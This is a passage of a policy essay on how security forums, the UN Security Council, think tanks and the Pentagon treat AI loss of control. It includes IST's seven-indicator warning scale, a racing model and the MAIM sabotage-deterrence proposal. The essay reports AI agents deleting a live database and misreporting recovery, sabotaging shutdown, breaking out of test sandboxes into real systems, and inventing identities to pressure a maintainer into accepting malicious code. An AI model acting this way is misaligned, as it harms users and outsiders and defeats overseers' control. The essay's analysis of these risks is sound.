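Trump and Xi met again in November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting that year's summit of Pacific economies. According to Stan (2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*), American limits on chip exports were still causing friction. On 19 November Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

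Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting. The leaders promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026) reports no new arms control agreement. Russia's presence matters because it has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and was not part of the Lima statement. The new dialogue would be an obvious place to ask Putin for the promise made in Lima.

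The most relevant result for military AI became known on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu reported. Bessent had earlier put human authority over important decisions on the American agenda. Neither government seems to have published the wording, so it is hard to say how firm the agreement is or whether China would describe it the same way.

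If Bessent's summary is accurate, the promise covers far more decisions than the one made in Lima. It applies to conventional war, where armies already use AI every day, and it could extend to early warning and advice to commanders. But it requires less of the people making those decisions, because being "involved" in a decision is weaker than having "control" of it. In Singapore, Meng complained about AI-selected targets in Iran. An officer who spent a few seconds approving each of those targets would still have been involved in every decision.

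## The Halifax forum and the Reagan National Defense Forum

The Halifax International Security Forum opened on 20 November 2026, the same day the US treasury secretary described the promise made in Shenzhen. Senator Chris Coons, one of the American legislators in Halifax, criticised the summit in China, saying "I saw an America diminished by Trump appealing to China" (Gillies, 2026, *Head of a Canadian security forum warns the world can no longer*). Coons was talking about American leadership rather than AI. But people who see a meeting with Xi as a humiliation may find it hard to support agreements with him, including those on keeping AI under control.

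Peter Van Praagh, a former adviser to a Canadian foreign minister, founded the Halifax forum in 2009. He calls it "an education opportunity for policymakers" in Be Giant's *'The United States has become so unpredictable now that nobody can wait'*. Colin Robertson, a former Canadian diplomat, approves of what he calls its "unabashed bias" towards defending the rules-based international order (Robertson (2023), in *HFX2023*).

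### AI on the agenda, 2023 to 2025

The 2023 Halifax forum began two weeks after the Bletchley summit, but AI played little part in its public programme. The Halifax International Security Forum (2023) listed no session on AI for the opening day. Nearly all the open sessions were about the war in Ukraine and its links to problems such as food shortages and climate change, according to CTV News' *Halifax security forum hosts former Israeli prime minister*.

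A year later, AI had its own plenary in the Halifax International Security Forum's programme (2024). In 2025, the sessions with AI in their titles were held in closed rooms instead.

| Year | Session | Speakers | Access | Framing, judging by the title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | "Era of Integrity: AI Applications Evolve" | Dominic Delmolino (Amazon Web Services), Senator Amy Klobuchar, Admiral Samuel Paparo (US Indo-Pacific Command) | On the record | Unclear |
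| 2024 | "Winner Takes It All: the Sino-American Tech Race" | James Baker (Pentagon), Pauline Neville-Jones (House of Lords), Tsuneo Watanabe (Sasakawa Peace Foundation) | Off the record | Competition |
| 2025 | "Artificial Advantages: China's Intelligent Approach" | Ming-chi Chen (Taiwan's deputy foreign minister), Christopher Porter (Google Cloud), Steve Tsang (University of London) | Chatham House Rule | Competition |
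| 2025 | "Smart Power: The AI Fight for the Future" | David Zapolsky (Amazon) | Chatham House Rule | Competition |

The speakers suggest that the 2024 plenary covered at least two subjects. Klobuchar had sponsored a bill against deceptive AI in elections, a form of misuse. Paparo commands the forces that would fight China, and earlier that day he had spoken in a plenary called "Sinking CRINK Inc" (the forum's abbreviation for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea). Google's Kent Walker, who had helped launch the election accord in Munich, also gave an on-the-record interview.

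The public sessions still covered technology in 2025. Zapolsky gave a public interview before his closed dinner, and a plenary called "Democracies Design Doodads" included the interim head of NATO's DIANA programme and the director of a Ukrainian defence technology group. But Canada's defence minister, David McGuinty, opened that year's meeting by listing challenges "from authoritarianism to disinformation", according to the Department of National Defence's *Minister McGuinty concludes 17th Halifax International Security Forum* (2025).

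Robertson reported in Policy Magazine that participants at the 2025 meeting heard that democracies might be ahead for now, but that China was much better at scaling up inventions and then sold affordable versions to poorer countries. He concluded that democracies "must compete or concede" in AI, quantum computing and secure communications, a choice that would make slowing down to test a model look like conceding.

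Amazon and Google each had three speakers on the 2024 agenda, who worked in areas such as government relations, cloud services, space policy and tracking hackers. Studying misalignment was not part of their jobs, though they may know a great deal about it. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 agenda lists anyone from OpenAI, Anthropic or a government AI safety institute.

The agenda also affects what well-informed guests talk about. In 2025, Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister who later described military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, was on a Halifax panel about defence spending. General Onno Eichelsheim, who warned in Singapore six months later about AI and escalation, spoke at a dinner on securing democracies. Either man could have raised AI anyway, but the hosts had invited them to discuss other subjects.

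### AI as the main theme in 2026

*Why Local Activists Oppose The Halifax International Security Forum* (Cosh, 2026) reports that AI was the main theme of the 2026 Halifax forum and that several on-the-record panels discussed it. The forum's partners included NATO, the arms maker Saab, and Cohere, a Canadian AI company in which the federal government had recently invested $1.6 billion.

Two other accounts of the same weekend do not mention AI. Hollingsworth (2026), in *World leaders gather in Halifax for international security forum*, reported that Ukraine was at the top of the agenda and that food security was a prominent theme, with experts due to examine shipping routes such as the Strait of Hormuz. Van Praagh told him that the forum was keeping Ukraine "front and centre". Cooperation Canada's *Bringing Defence and Development into the Same Conversation* (2026) recalls the Ukrainian participants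 and a prize for Sudanese volunteers.

The three accounts differ for ordinary reasons. Hollingsworth was writing on the first evening, before most of the panels. Cooperation Canada represents development charities, so it would naturally remember Sudan. Cosh was mainly covering a protest outside the hotel. AI was probably the official theme, but it did not dominate everyone's weekend. None of the three accounts quotes a speaker on AI, so there is no good basis for classifying the panels by how they framed it.

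The session titles don't show how much of the programme was about AI either, because the organisers gave many sessions names with the initials "AI", such as "Agenda: Ideals" and "Antisemitism, Insidious". Counting these titles would greatly exaggerate the technology's share of the programme.

Canadaland's *Canada Hosted Huge Defence Summit* (2026), a podcast episode released on 1 December, names a deepfake of President Trump saying that he was in therapy as one of the highlights. The episode's summary does not explain who made the video or why the forum showed it. Satire seems the likeliest purpose, since the video would fool few defence officials, but the organisers may also have wanted to demonstrate how good such fakes had become. Either way, a fake that the audience recognises is not the kind of deception that companies promised at Munich to fight, though a clip of it could mislead people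 who saw it later without the context.

About 150 protesters outside had a more serious complaint about AI, which was Israel's use of it in Gaza. One of them told Cosh that opposition to a proposed AI data centre in Nova Scotia had increased their numbers. The protesters were worried about how a democracy uses AI, and none of the AI titles from 2024 and 2025 suggests that danger.

### What Ipsos asked the public

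Ipsos, which carries out an annual survey for the Halifax forum, has asked about loss of control more directly than the forum has addressed it in session titles. *Disinformation, hacking seen as top threats; Reputation of America drops* (Ipsos, 2025) reports the results of the 2025 edition, which questioned more than 23,000 people in 30 countries online between 19 September and 3 October. Disinformation and hacking tied as the top threats, at 77 percent each.

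In the 2026 edition, published two days after the forum ended, Ipsos (2026) found that 66 percent of people across 30 countries believed an AI-based defence system could threaten humanity. The fear that such a system could "break free of human control" had risen sharply, among the fastest of any in the survey, but still ranked behind disinformation (77 percent) and hacking (76 percent).

| Question | Share agreeing in 2026 |
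|---|---|
| The world has become more dangerous over the past year | 81% |
| Disinformation is a real threat | 77% |
| Hacking for fraud or espionage is a real threat | 76% |
| An AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity | 66% |
| Another major conflict between global powers is likely within 25 years | 64% |

People had this fear before the current models were released. In an earlier survey, listed on Ipsos' *Global Advisor* page, six in ten people saw a threat from AI-based defence systems, and only 43 percent were confident that their government could respond. If the questions were comparable, the figure is now only slightly above that earlier level, despite its recent sharp rise.

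Respondents could call every item on the list a threat, and most chose several, so the two-thirds figure does not mean that two-thirds of people consider this a priority. The Munich Security Index, which ranks risks against each other, placed AI only in the middle of its list. Ipsos also asked about a defence system, which probably made people think of armed robots in films. The survey does not measure how many people fear a less dramatic danger, such as a model that quietly misleads its users.

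Even so, an organiser could hardly justify leaving loss of control off a programme by arguing that the idea is too obscure for a general audience. Its own pollster has put the idea to people in 30 countries, and most found it believable.

### Can a forum of democracies discuss a shared danger?

The best argument that the Halifax forum can help address misalignment is that the most capable models are mostly built in the United States, so democracies could do a lot without Beijing. They could pay for research, require tests before armed forces use a model, and share what they learn about failures. The people who would have to do this go to Halifax, and those who attended in 2025 included eight US senators and several defence ministers.

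A meeting of friendly countries may also be a better place to admit mistakes. A general whose staff had relied on a misleading AI model would be foolish to admit this in front of Chinese officers, but might do so at a closed dinner in Halifax. The forum does not need an agreed text, so no government can veto the subject. Its theme of democracy is also relevant, since a system that nobody can correct would threaten elected government whichever country had built it.

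The opposite argument is that the organising idea determines which dangers a forum discusses. Van Praagh told Be Giant that the real challenge was how to deal with "the Russia-China threat". In 2023 he kept the programme on Ukraine rather than Gaza because, according to CTV News, he thought a change of theme would have suited non-democratic countries. An organiser who applied that test to AI might well avoid a session on whether American companies can control their own models, because it would suit Beijing.

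Climate change threatens democracies and autocracies alike, but it got onto the forum's 2023 programme through its connection to the war in Ukraine. Misaligned AI is also a shared danger, and it could similarly get onto the programme as one more reason to fear China and to hurry.

A further obstacle is that neither the 2024 nor the 2025 agenda includes an official from Beijing. The speakers on China were people such as Taiwanese officials, Tibetan campaigners and academics in London. They may understand the Chinese government very well, but they cannot commit it to an agreement with American officials on when to report an AI incident. At the Xiangshan Forum, by contrast, American and Chinese officials could meet.

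I think the first argument is right about what the forum could do, but the second better describes what it has done. Halifax is a poor place to negotiate with rivals, but democracies can ask whether their own systems are safe without rivals present. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 programme had a session dedicated to that question. The 2026 panels may have done better, and a transcript of them would be better evidence than session titles.

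### The Pentagon's absence and the Reagan forum

Halifax has also lost many of the people who know most about American military AI. In 2024 Admiral Paparo was on the AI plenary, and Baker, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-term strategic assessment, attended the dinner on the technology race. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted officials' participation in think tank events, and Gillies reports that it barred Pentagon officials from the 2026 forum.

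US officials, legislators and arms makers still meet each December at the Reagan National Defense Forum, held at Ronald Reagan's presidential library in California. Pete Hegseth spoke at the 2025 meeting, two weeks after senior American commanders stayed away from the Halifax forum.

An audience like this could act quickly on a warning about misalignment. Officials can decide which tests a model must pass before the armed forces use it, legislators can pay for the tests, and companies would have to build models that pass them. But officials also want new equipment soon and companies want to sell it, so both have reasons to dislike delay. Attendance isn't evidence of what people believe about AI, since an official who worries that a model might hide its failures and one who worries only about China would both have good reasons to go.

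## Attempts to put loss of control before security audiences

About two weeks after the 2025 Halifax forum, a security conference in Australia held a session on whether people can keep control of advanced AI.

### The Sydney Dialogue

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank, runs the Sydney Dialogue, a conference on technology and security. On 4 December 2025 its convenor, David Wroe, asked two guests about "P(doom)", slang for the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his warnings on the subject, put it close to 100 percent. Daisy McGregor, who leads UK policy at Anthropic, said it was above zero but lower than she had thought a few years earlier.

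"You can't indefinitely control something way smarter than you," Yampolskiy said, according to The Strategist's *Debating AI armageddon at The Sydney Dialogue* (2025). A safety method would have to stop every model from every company from ever making a big mistake, which he thought very unlikely. His argument depends largely on the word "indefinitely". If the chance of a fatal mistake were 1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. But if the risk began at 1 percent and halved every year as safety methods improved, the total would stay at about 2 percent. His conclusion therefore requires that control does not get much easier with practice, which is plausible if each new system is harder to control than the last.

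Asked for a concrete danger, he suggested that an AI agent might want to cool the planet so that its servers ran better, and might harm people as a side effect. He said nobody should be allowed to build such a system without a guarantee that this would not happen.

McGregor had worked for the British government at the time of the Bletchley summit. She said she had worried then less about what the models could do than about how much each one improved on the last, while governments had no expertise and were doing nothing. Several governments had since set up institutes and begun testing models before release, and she was now more confident that researchers could solve the safety problems while companies kept developing AI.

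The two were partly answering different questions. Yampolskiy doubted that lasting control is possible, and McGregor replied with evidence that governments are paying more attention, which could be true even if Yampolskiy is right. But Yampolskiy's demand for a guarantee would rule out almost any technology, and it makes sense only if the possible harm is so large and permanent that ordinary safety standards do not apply. McGregor's employer also has an interest in the view that safety research can keep pace with development. Both speakers thought that more computing power, without new breakthroughs, could produce AI as clever as people, which would leave little time for safety research.

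The Strategist is ASPI's own publication, and its account quotes no minister or officer responding to either speaker. Officials in the audience could listen to Yampolskiy without having to say whether they agreed. ASPI's *AI's well that ends well* (2025) also lists a session with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, on how to reach AI's goals safely.

### Three debates in the UN Security Council

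Governments had to state a position at the UN Security Council, which has held three high-level meetings on AI. The Council's presidency rotates, and the country holding it helps decide who briefs the members.

| | July 2023 | December 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Britain | United States | South Korea |
| Expert briefers | Jack Clark (Anthropic), Yi Zeng (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | Yann LeCun (Meta), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) | Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Yejin Choi (Stanford) |
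| Closest the experts came to loss of control | Zeng on preventing human extinction | LeCun on AI surpassing human intellect, which he welcomed | Bengio on AI operating irreversibly outside anyone's control |

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July 2023, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Zeng, a scientist from a Chinese state academy, told members that they needed near- and long-term strategies to prevent superintelligence from causing human extinction, Glenn (2023) reported in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*. Zeng raised this most extreme form of the danger more than three months before Bletchley. Clark traced the threat to AI's potential for misuse and its unpredictability, according to IISD's *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts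 on Peace, Sustainable Development* (2023). Clark, whose own company is one of the firms developing AI, did not want "a small number of firms competing with one another" to dictate how it developed, VOA reported.

At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to Global News' *UN Security Council holds 1st meeting on AI* (2023). The Chinese phrase is closer to loss of control, but it could equally describe poorly governed technology, since a horse can bolt because its rider is careless.

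Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described the 2024 meeting beforehand as one of the main events of the American presidency of the Security Council. The US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired it, and Li thanked him for inviting her in *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security* (2024). Like Yampolskiy, LeCun had no doubt that AI would one day surpass human intellect, but LeCun expected the result to be "a new period of enlightenment for humanity", the United Nations reported. Britain, which had hosted the Bletchley summit a year earlier, published its deputy ambassador's speech under the title *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security* (Kariuki).

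On 24 September 2025, Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, gave the Council its most direct warning about misalignment. He named three risks: concentrated power, malicious use, and misalignment, which at its extreme means loss of control. He said that scientists still did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions, and that governments should plan for a loss of control even if it was unlikely. He also asked for technology to verify AI agreements, since countries that do not trust each other will want proof of compliance. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) records what governments said on the first day of the debate.

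South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, who chaired the meeting, borrowed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to eat its owners. He warned of what would follow if AI escaped human control, but his examples of disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks all involved people misusing AI.

Russia gave one of the strongest warnings, though it opposed most of the forums where governments had tried to address the danger. Its delegate said that a race to outpace rivals with a poorly understood and uncontrolled technology, without equal efforts on safety, could threaten humanity's existence, and that AI must never dominate people. But he argued that the Security Council was the wrong place to discuss AI because Western states have too many seats there, and he criticised the Bletchley summit and the 2024 Seoul meeting as exclusive.

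China's vice-minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said that AI must remain under human control. In the same sentence he asked states to prevent lethal weapons that operate without human intervention, so he may have meant human control over the use of force. He also complained about technological barriers, as Xi Jinping did in Shanghai the following year.

Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that superintelligence was "on the horizon". He listed new chemical and biological weapons, disinformation, miscalculation and unintended escalation as dangers, but did not mention that such a system might disobey. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, repeated a philosopher's joke about the claim that computers will never do what people do because people created them, which is "what the ape said about us". He then turned to cyberattacks and disinformation. Pakistan's defence minister warned that AI leaves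 less time to decide, a warning Pakistani officers also gave elsewhere.

The United States rejected the idea. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, counted "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations he said endanger progress, according to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*. He wanted American AI to become the global standard and opposed any central control of AI by international bodies.

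For many poorer countries, the main problem was access. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. This priority is reasonable for governments that have no frontier models of their own. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* identifies a different common theme, the dual use of AI for good and harm. This fits a debate in which most speakers attributed AI's risks to misuse.

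Delegates usually bring prepared speeches, so the debate is probably better evidence of what their governments had already decided to say than of how they responded to Bengio. The speeches suggest that loss of control had become a respectable topic by 2025, but few of the governments that mentioned it asked for measures to prevent it.

### A warning scale for security officials

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, tried to give officials a method they could use. Its paper *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) borrowed indications and warning, which American intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. Analysts decide in advance which signs to look for, such as troop movements, and call these indicators. Evidence that one of them has occurred is an indication. The method would be familiar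 to people with Kelly's background as a former FBI agent and US National Security Council staff member.

The report proposes seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** A system secretly pursues a misaligned goal while appearing to behave.
- **Manipulation:** It exploits vulnerable users or its operators.
- **Deception:** It systematically creates false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** It avoids shutdown, correction or replacement.
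- **Unauthorised acquisition of resources:** It obtains access, money or help beyond what people have allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** It has learned the wrong aim in training, like the agent that ran to the coin's usual place.
- **Drift:** Its good behaviour gradually wears away after release.

A colour-coded scale then turns the evidence into a level of warning, much as governments do with terrorist threats.

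| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that agree on one indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across real uses, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
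| 5, emergency | Control has failed, corrections do not work, and harm occurs at scale |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most, because after it people may be unable to reverse the damage. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma says policymakers need to know what to ask, but not the technical details of alignment. Kelly defines national security as protecting a society's ability to govern itself. Under that definition, losing control of AI is a threat "regardless of which nation develops it", so defence officials have reason to worry about models built in their own country.

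One example is an AI coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, although its users had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It also created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly said that nobody could restore the data. In another example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials run by Palisade Research. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced such behaviour but did not always stop it.

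Other examples are much weaker. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a study that found security flaws in about 12 percent of more than 7,700 AI-written files, and classify this as goal misgeneralisation. But human programmers also write insecure code, and a model that copies their mistakes is not escaping human control. Including such cases makes warning signs look more common than they are.

A harder problem with the method is that nobody has seen an AI system escape control permanently. Cold War analysts could study earlier wars to learn which preparations come before an attack, but nobody knows which signs would come before a permanent loss of control, or whether a model that lies about a database is any closer to it than one that does not. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that there is no hard evidence yet of AI's potential for loss of control, but they also report that all seven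 indicators have appeared. These statements are compatible only if the indicators are clues rather than stages on a known path.

They took no position on the current level in February. Six months later the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) applied the scale to three sets of incidents:

- OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 autonomous actions over four and a half days.
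- Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The instructions had said that there was no internet access, but somebody had configured the environment wrongly. One model published a software package that ran on 15 outsiders' systems.
- The UK AI Security Institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests, 15 of them by a Claude Mythos 5 agent. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused.

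IST rated the incidents at Level 2. It thought the agents were fixed on finishing their tasks and had no broader goal, and noted that some safeguards were off and nobody was monitoring in real time. That rating is reasonable, but the scale could support a higher one. The British case involved deception, manipulation and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and two indicators in the same system can be enough for Level 3. Signs that a behaviour is becoming more sophisticated can also be enough, and OpenAI reported that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. The scale is still useful for discussion even if two careful analysts can read it differently, but a government that wanted to tie actions to the levels would have to decide who assigns them.

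It would also need the evidence, and AI companies hold the records of what their models did. A spy satellite, by contrast, can count tanks without their owner's cooperation. IST found that the disclosures varied in detail, and asked what the test instructions had said. OpenAI hired outside reviewers, but one of them, METR, stressed that its review would be brief and would not fully investigate the causes.

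Officials also still lack a common definition of loss of control. Apollo Research notes that the term now appears in a Californian law, a US Senate bill and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, without a shared understanding of what it means in practice. The Senate bill, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, covers systems that behave contrary to instructions or operate beyond their intended scope, which would include ordinary faults. Goldstein's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, uses "control" to cover both models that deceive their makers and criminals or terrorists who use AI to make weapons. A security audience will find the second danger more familiar and may notice only that one.

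IST's approach could also interest the governments that spoke about access at the UN. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a system for distributing aid that learns to maximise delivery speed and so neglects people who are hard to reach. In a poor or war-torn country with few auditors, the mistake could go unnoticed for a long time.

### When rivalry makes developers less careful

Better warnings will not help much if governments feel they must press on. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI.

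Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its "enmity". Enmity ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

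Suppose team A has a skill of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and their enmity is 0.5. If A takes full care, its score is −0.2. B can overtake A with a care level just under 0.7, which gives B a payoff of nearly 0.7. Letting A win safely would be worth only 0.5 to B, so B takes less than full care and A has to respond.

A is secure once it has lowered its care to 0.6. To overtake A, B would have to lower its own care below 0.3, for a payoff of less than 0.3. Letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to B, so B has nothing to gain by overtaking. A wins with a 40 percent chance of disaster, although it was ahead all along and both teams wanted to avoid disaster.

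When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's care equals its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. Enmity therefore lowers the leader's care only when it is larger than the lead.

| Leader's advantage in skill | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 80% | 90% |

In the full model, where skill varies at random, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can increase the danger. Better information about skill can also increase it, because a team that does not know how close its rivals are has less reason to take fewer precautions to match them.

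The model simplifies heavily by assuming that one team wins everything, that care always slows a team down, that everyone knows how dangerous a given level of care is, and that teams choose once and cannot negotiate, inspect or attack each other. Real developers might find that a more controllable model is also a better product, in which case care would put them at less of a disadvantage. They might also underestimate the danger, which would make outcomes worse than those in the table.

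Another objection is that rivals may fear an uncontrolled system too. Goldstein makes this case for the United States and China, which have an "obvious shared interest" in avoiding disaster, as Washington and Moscow did in the Cold War. The model already includes such fear, since both teams give a disaster the lowest possible value. Enmity in the model depends on how much worse a disaster seems than a rival's success. If American and Chinese leaders came to see loss of control as far worse, their enmity would fall and a clear leader could take full care. In a close race, though, even low enmity leaves a large risk (50 percent in the table). Shared fear would do more good if it led the rivals to make an agreement they could verify, which the model does not allow.

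### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that rivals would keep such an agreement without the threat of force. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, a company with Pentagon contracts. They warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, as some people in the Cold War thought it "better dead than Red". In the race model, this is an enmity close to 1. For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

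Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument starts with a state that hands AI research over to AI entirely. The state could run ten thousand copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade's work would take a year. They think that losing control of such a process, at full speed and with today's safeguards, is "highly likely and the default".

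If a state rushed to build superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to stop it whatever they believed about alignment. The state could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate its rivals. Rivals could attack its data centres fairly easily, and the state could not defend those sites well. A government that understands this should expect its rivals to disable any such project, so it should not begin one.

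The threat has several steps:

1. Spies learn what a rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training process or the computer chips, so that the finished AI disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks hit power or cooling systems.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is probably unnecessary.
5. The conflict widens to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

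The MAIM proposal suits a security audience because a general who has never worried about misalignment can accept it out of fear of a rival. It combines two of the four framings, loss of control and competition, but uses them to argue for slowing down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports it partly for this reason, arguing that mutual deterrence slows both sides whereas a race speeds them up. Although MAIM gives states a reason not to race, it gives them little extra reason to be careful. A very safe project would be as much of a target as a reckless one, since a superintelligence that obeys its owner also threatens everyone else.

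The arrangement also depends on detection, and satellites cannot show what software a data centre is running. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes only one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the office messaging service Slack. They add that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and that AI inspectors might one day check a site without revealing its secrets. The first reply is strong as long as security stays poor. The last would require both governments to trust one AI system to report honestly on another, and learning how to build such a trustworthy system would solve a good part of the original problem.

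*Against racing to AGI* also warns that better surveillance could expose covert sabotage, and that AI projects could become very resistant to cyberattack. Missile strikes would then be the only remaining threat, which would be a dangerously unstable situation. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that a state cannot easily escape the threat by building underground, which takes three to five times as long and would bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars. They want governments to agree not to try, as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

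The most serious objection is the risk of escalation, since a government could mistake an innocent failure for an attack and retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often fail for innocent reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. They propose that states make the steps of escalation clear to each other in advance, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Knowing the steps helps only if each side can tell which one the other has taken, which secret sabotage is meant to prevent. The new US–China incident channel might help a little, since each government could ask the other about a suspicious failure, but neither would have much reason to believe a denial.

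Sabotage could also create the danger it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest corrupting a rival's training data or the internal values its model learns. The attacker could not be sure of damaging only the model's abilities, and might instead weaken the training that keeps it obedient. Cutting the power would be safer but harder to hide.

The historical evidence for the idea is mixed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These cases show that states will sabotage a programme they fear, but not that the prospect of sabotage stops a determined government from starting one. North Korea built its bomb despite the cyberattacks. None of the three targets was as strong as its attacker, so the cases are weak evidence of how China or the United States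 would respond to losing a data centre worth billions of dollars.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that governments wanting the benefits of more capable AI will accept inspections to avoid being attacked. Bengio also wanted agreements that states can verify, and he asked the Security Council for them, but he wanted to reach them without first threatening data centres.

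## What the US defence establishment did about frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

American companies build most of the leading frontier models, so the United States is the best place to compare what security officials say about AI with what they do. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, did not mention AI in his prepared speech in Singapore in May 2026. By then he had ordered the whole Pentagon to adopt AI as fast as possible and had blacklisted one of the companies that develop it.

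### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth sent senior leaders a strategy for building an "AI-first" fighting force. In the memorandum, issued under the Pentagon's new name (Department of War, 2026), he described military AI as a race and concluded that "speed wins".

He started seven projects, each with a single leader who must show progress every month. One gives three million civilian and military staff access to commercial models. Another develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for buying them. A new board can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. Military exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding.

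Hegseth wrote in the unclassified strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here more likely means agreement between departments, a sense officials also use, because the surrounding sentences are about adoption rates and how quickly teams learn. If so, the strategy does not mention misaligned AI. A safety researcher would take the sentence to mean that the Pentagon had considered misaligned AI and decided to accept the risk. On either reading, the people running the seven projects have no instruction to look for misaligned AI.

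Hegseth's argument for moving quickly has some merit, because troops who use a model every day will find many of its faults sooner than a laboratory would, and he wanted their feedback within days. However, they can report only the faults they notice.

Under the heading of "responsible AI", he asked for models free of "ideological 'tuning'" and said that within 180 days every contract for AI services should allow "any lawful use". The second demand led to the dispute with Anthropic.

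### Strikes on Iran and a command for autonomous warfare

In the war with Iran, AI tools helped the Pentagon choose targets faster, but it does not appear to have published how many of the software's suggested targets people rejected. That number would be better evidence of human control than any promise to keep a person involved. A very low rejection rate could mean that the software was excellent or that tired officers were approving whatever it gave them, and investigators would need to check a sample of strikes to find out which.

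Iran also seems to have used American AI. In September 2026, Hendrix read a Washington audience a Wall Street Journal headline reporting that, according to Anthropic, Iran had used the company's model to target US Navy warships (*AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026). Officials who worry about misuse and those who worry about rivals could both cite the case. Neither country's reported use of AI involved a system acting against the people using it.

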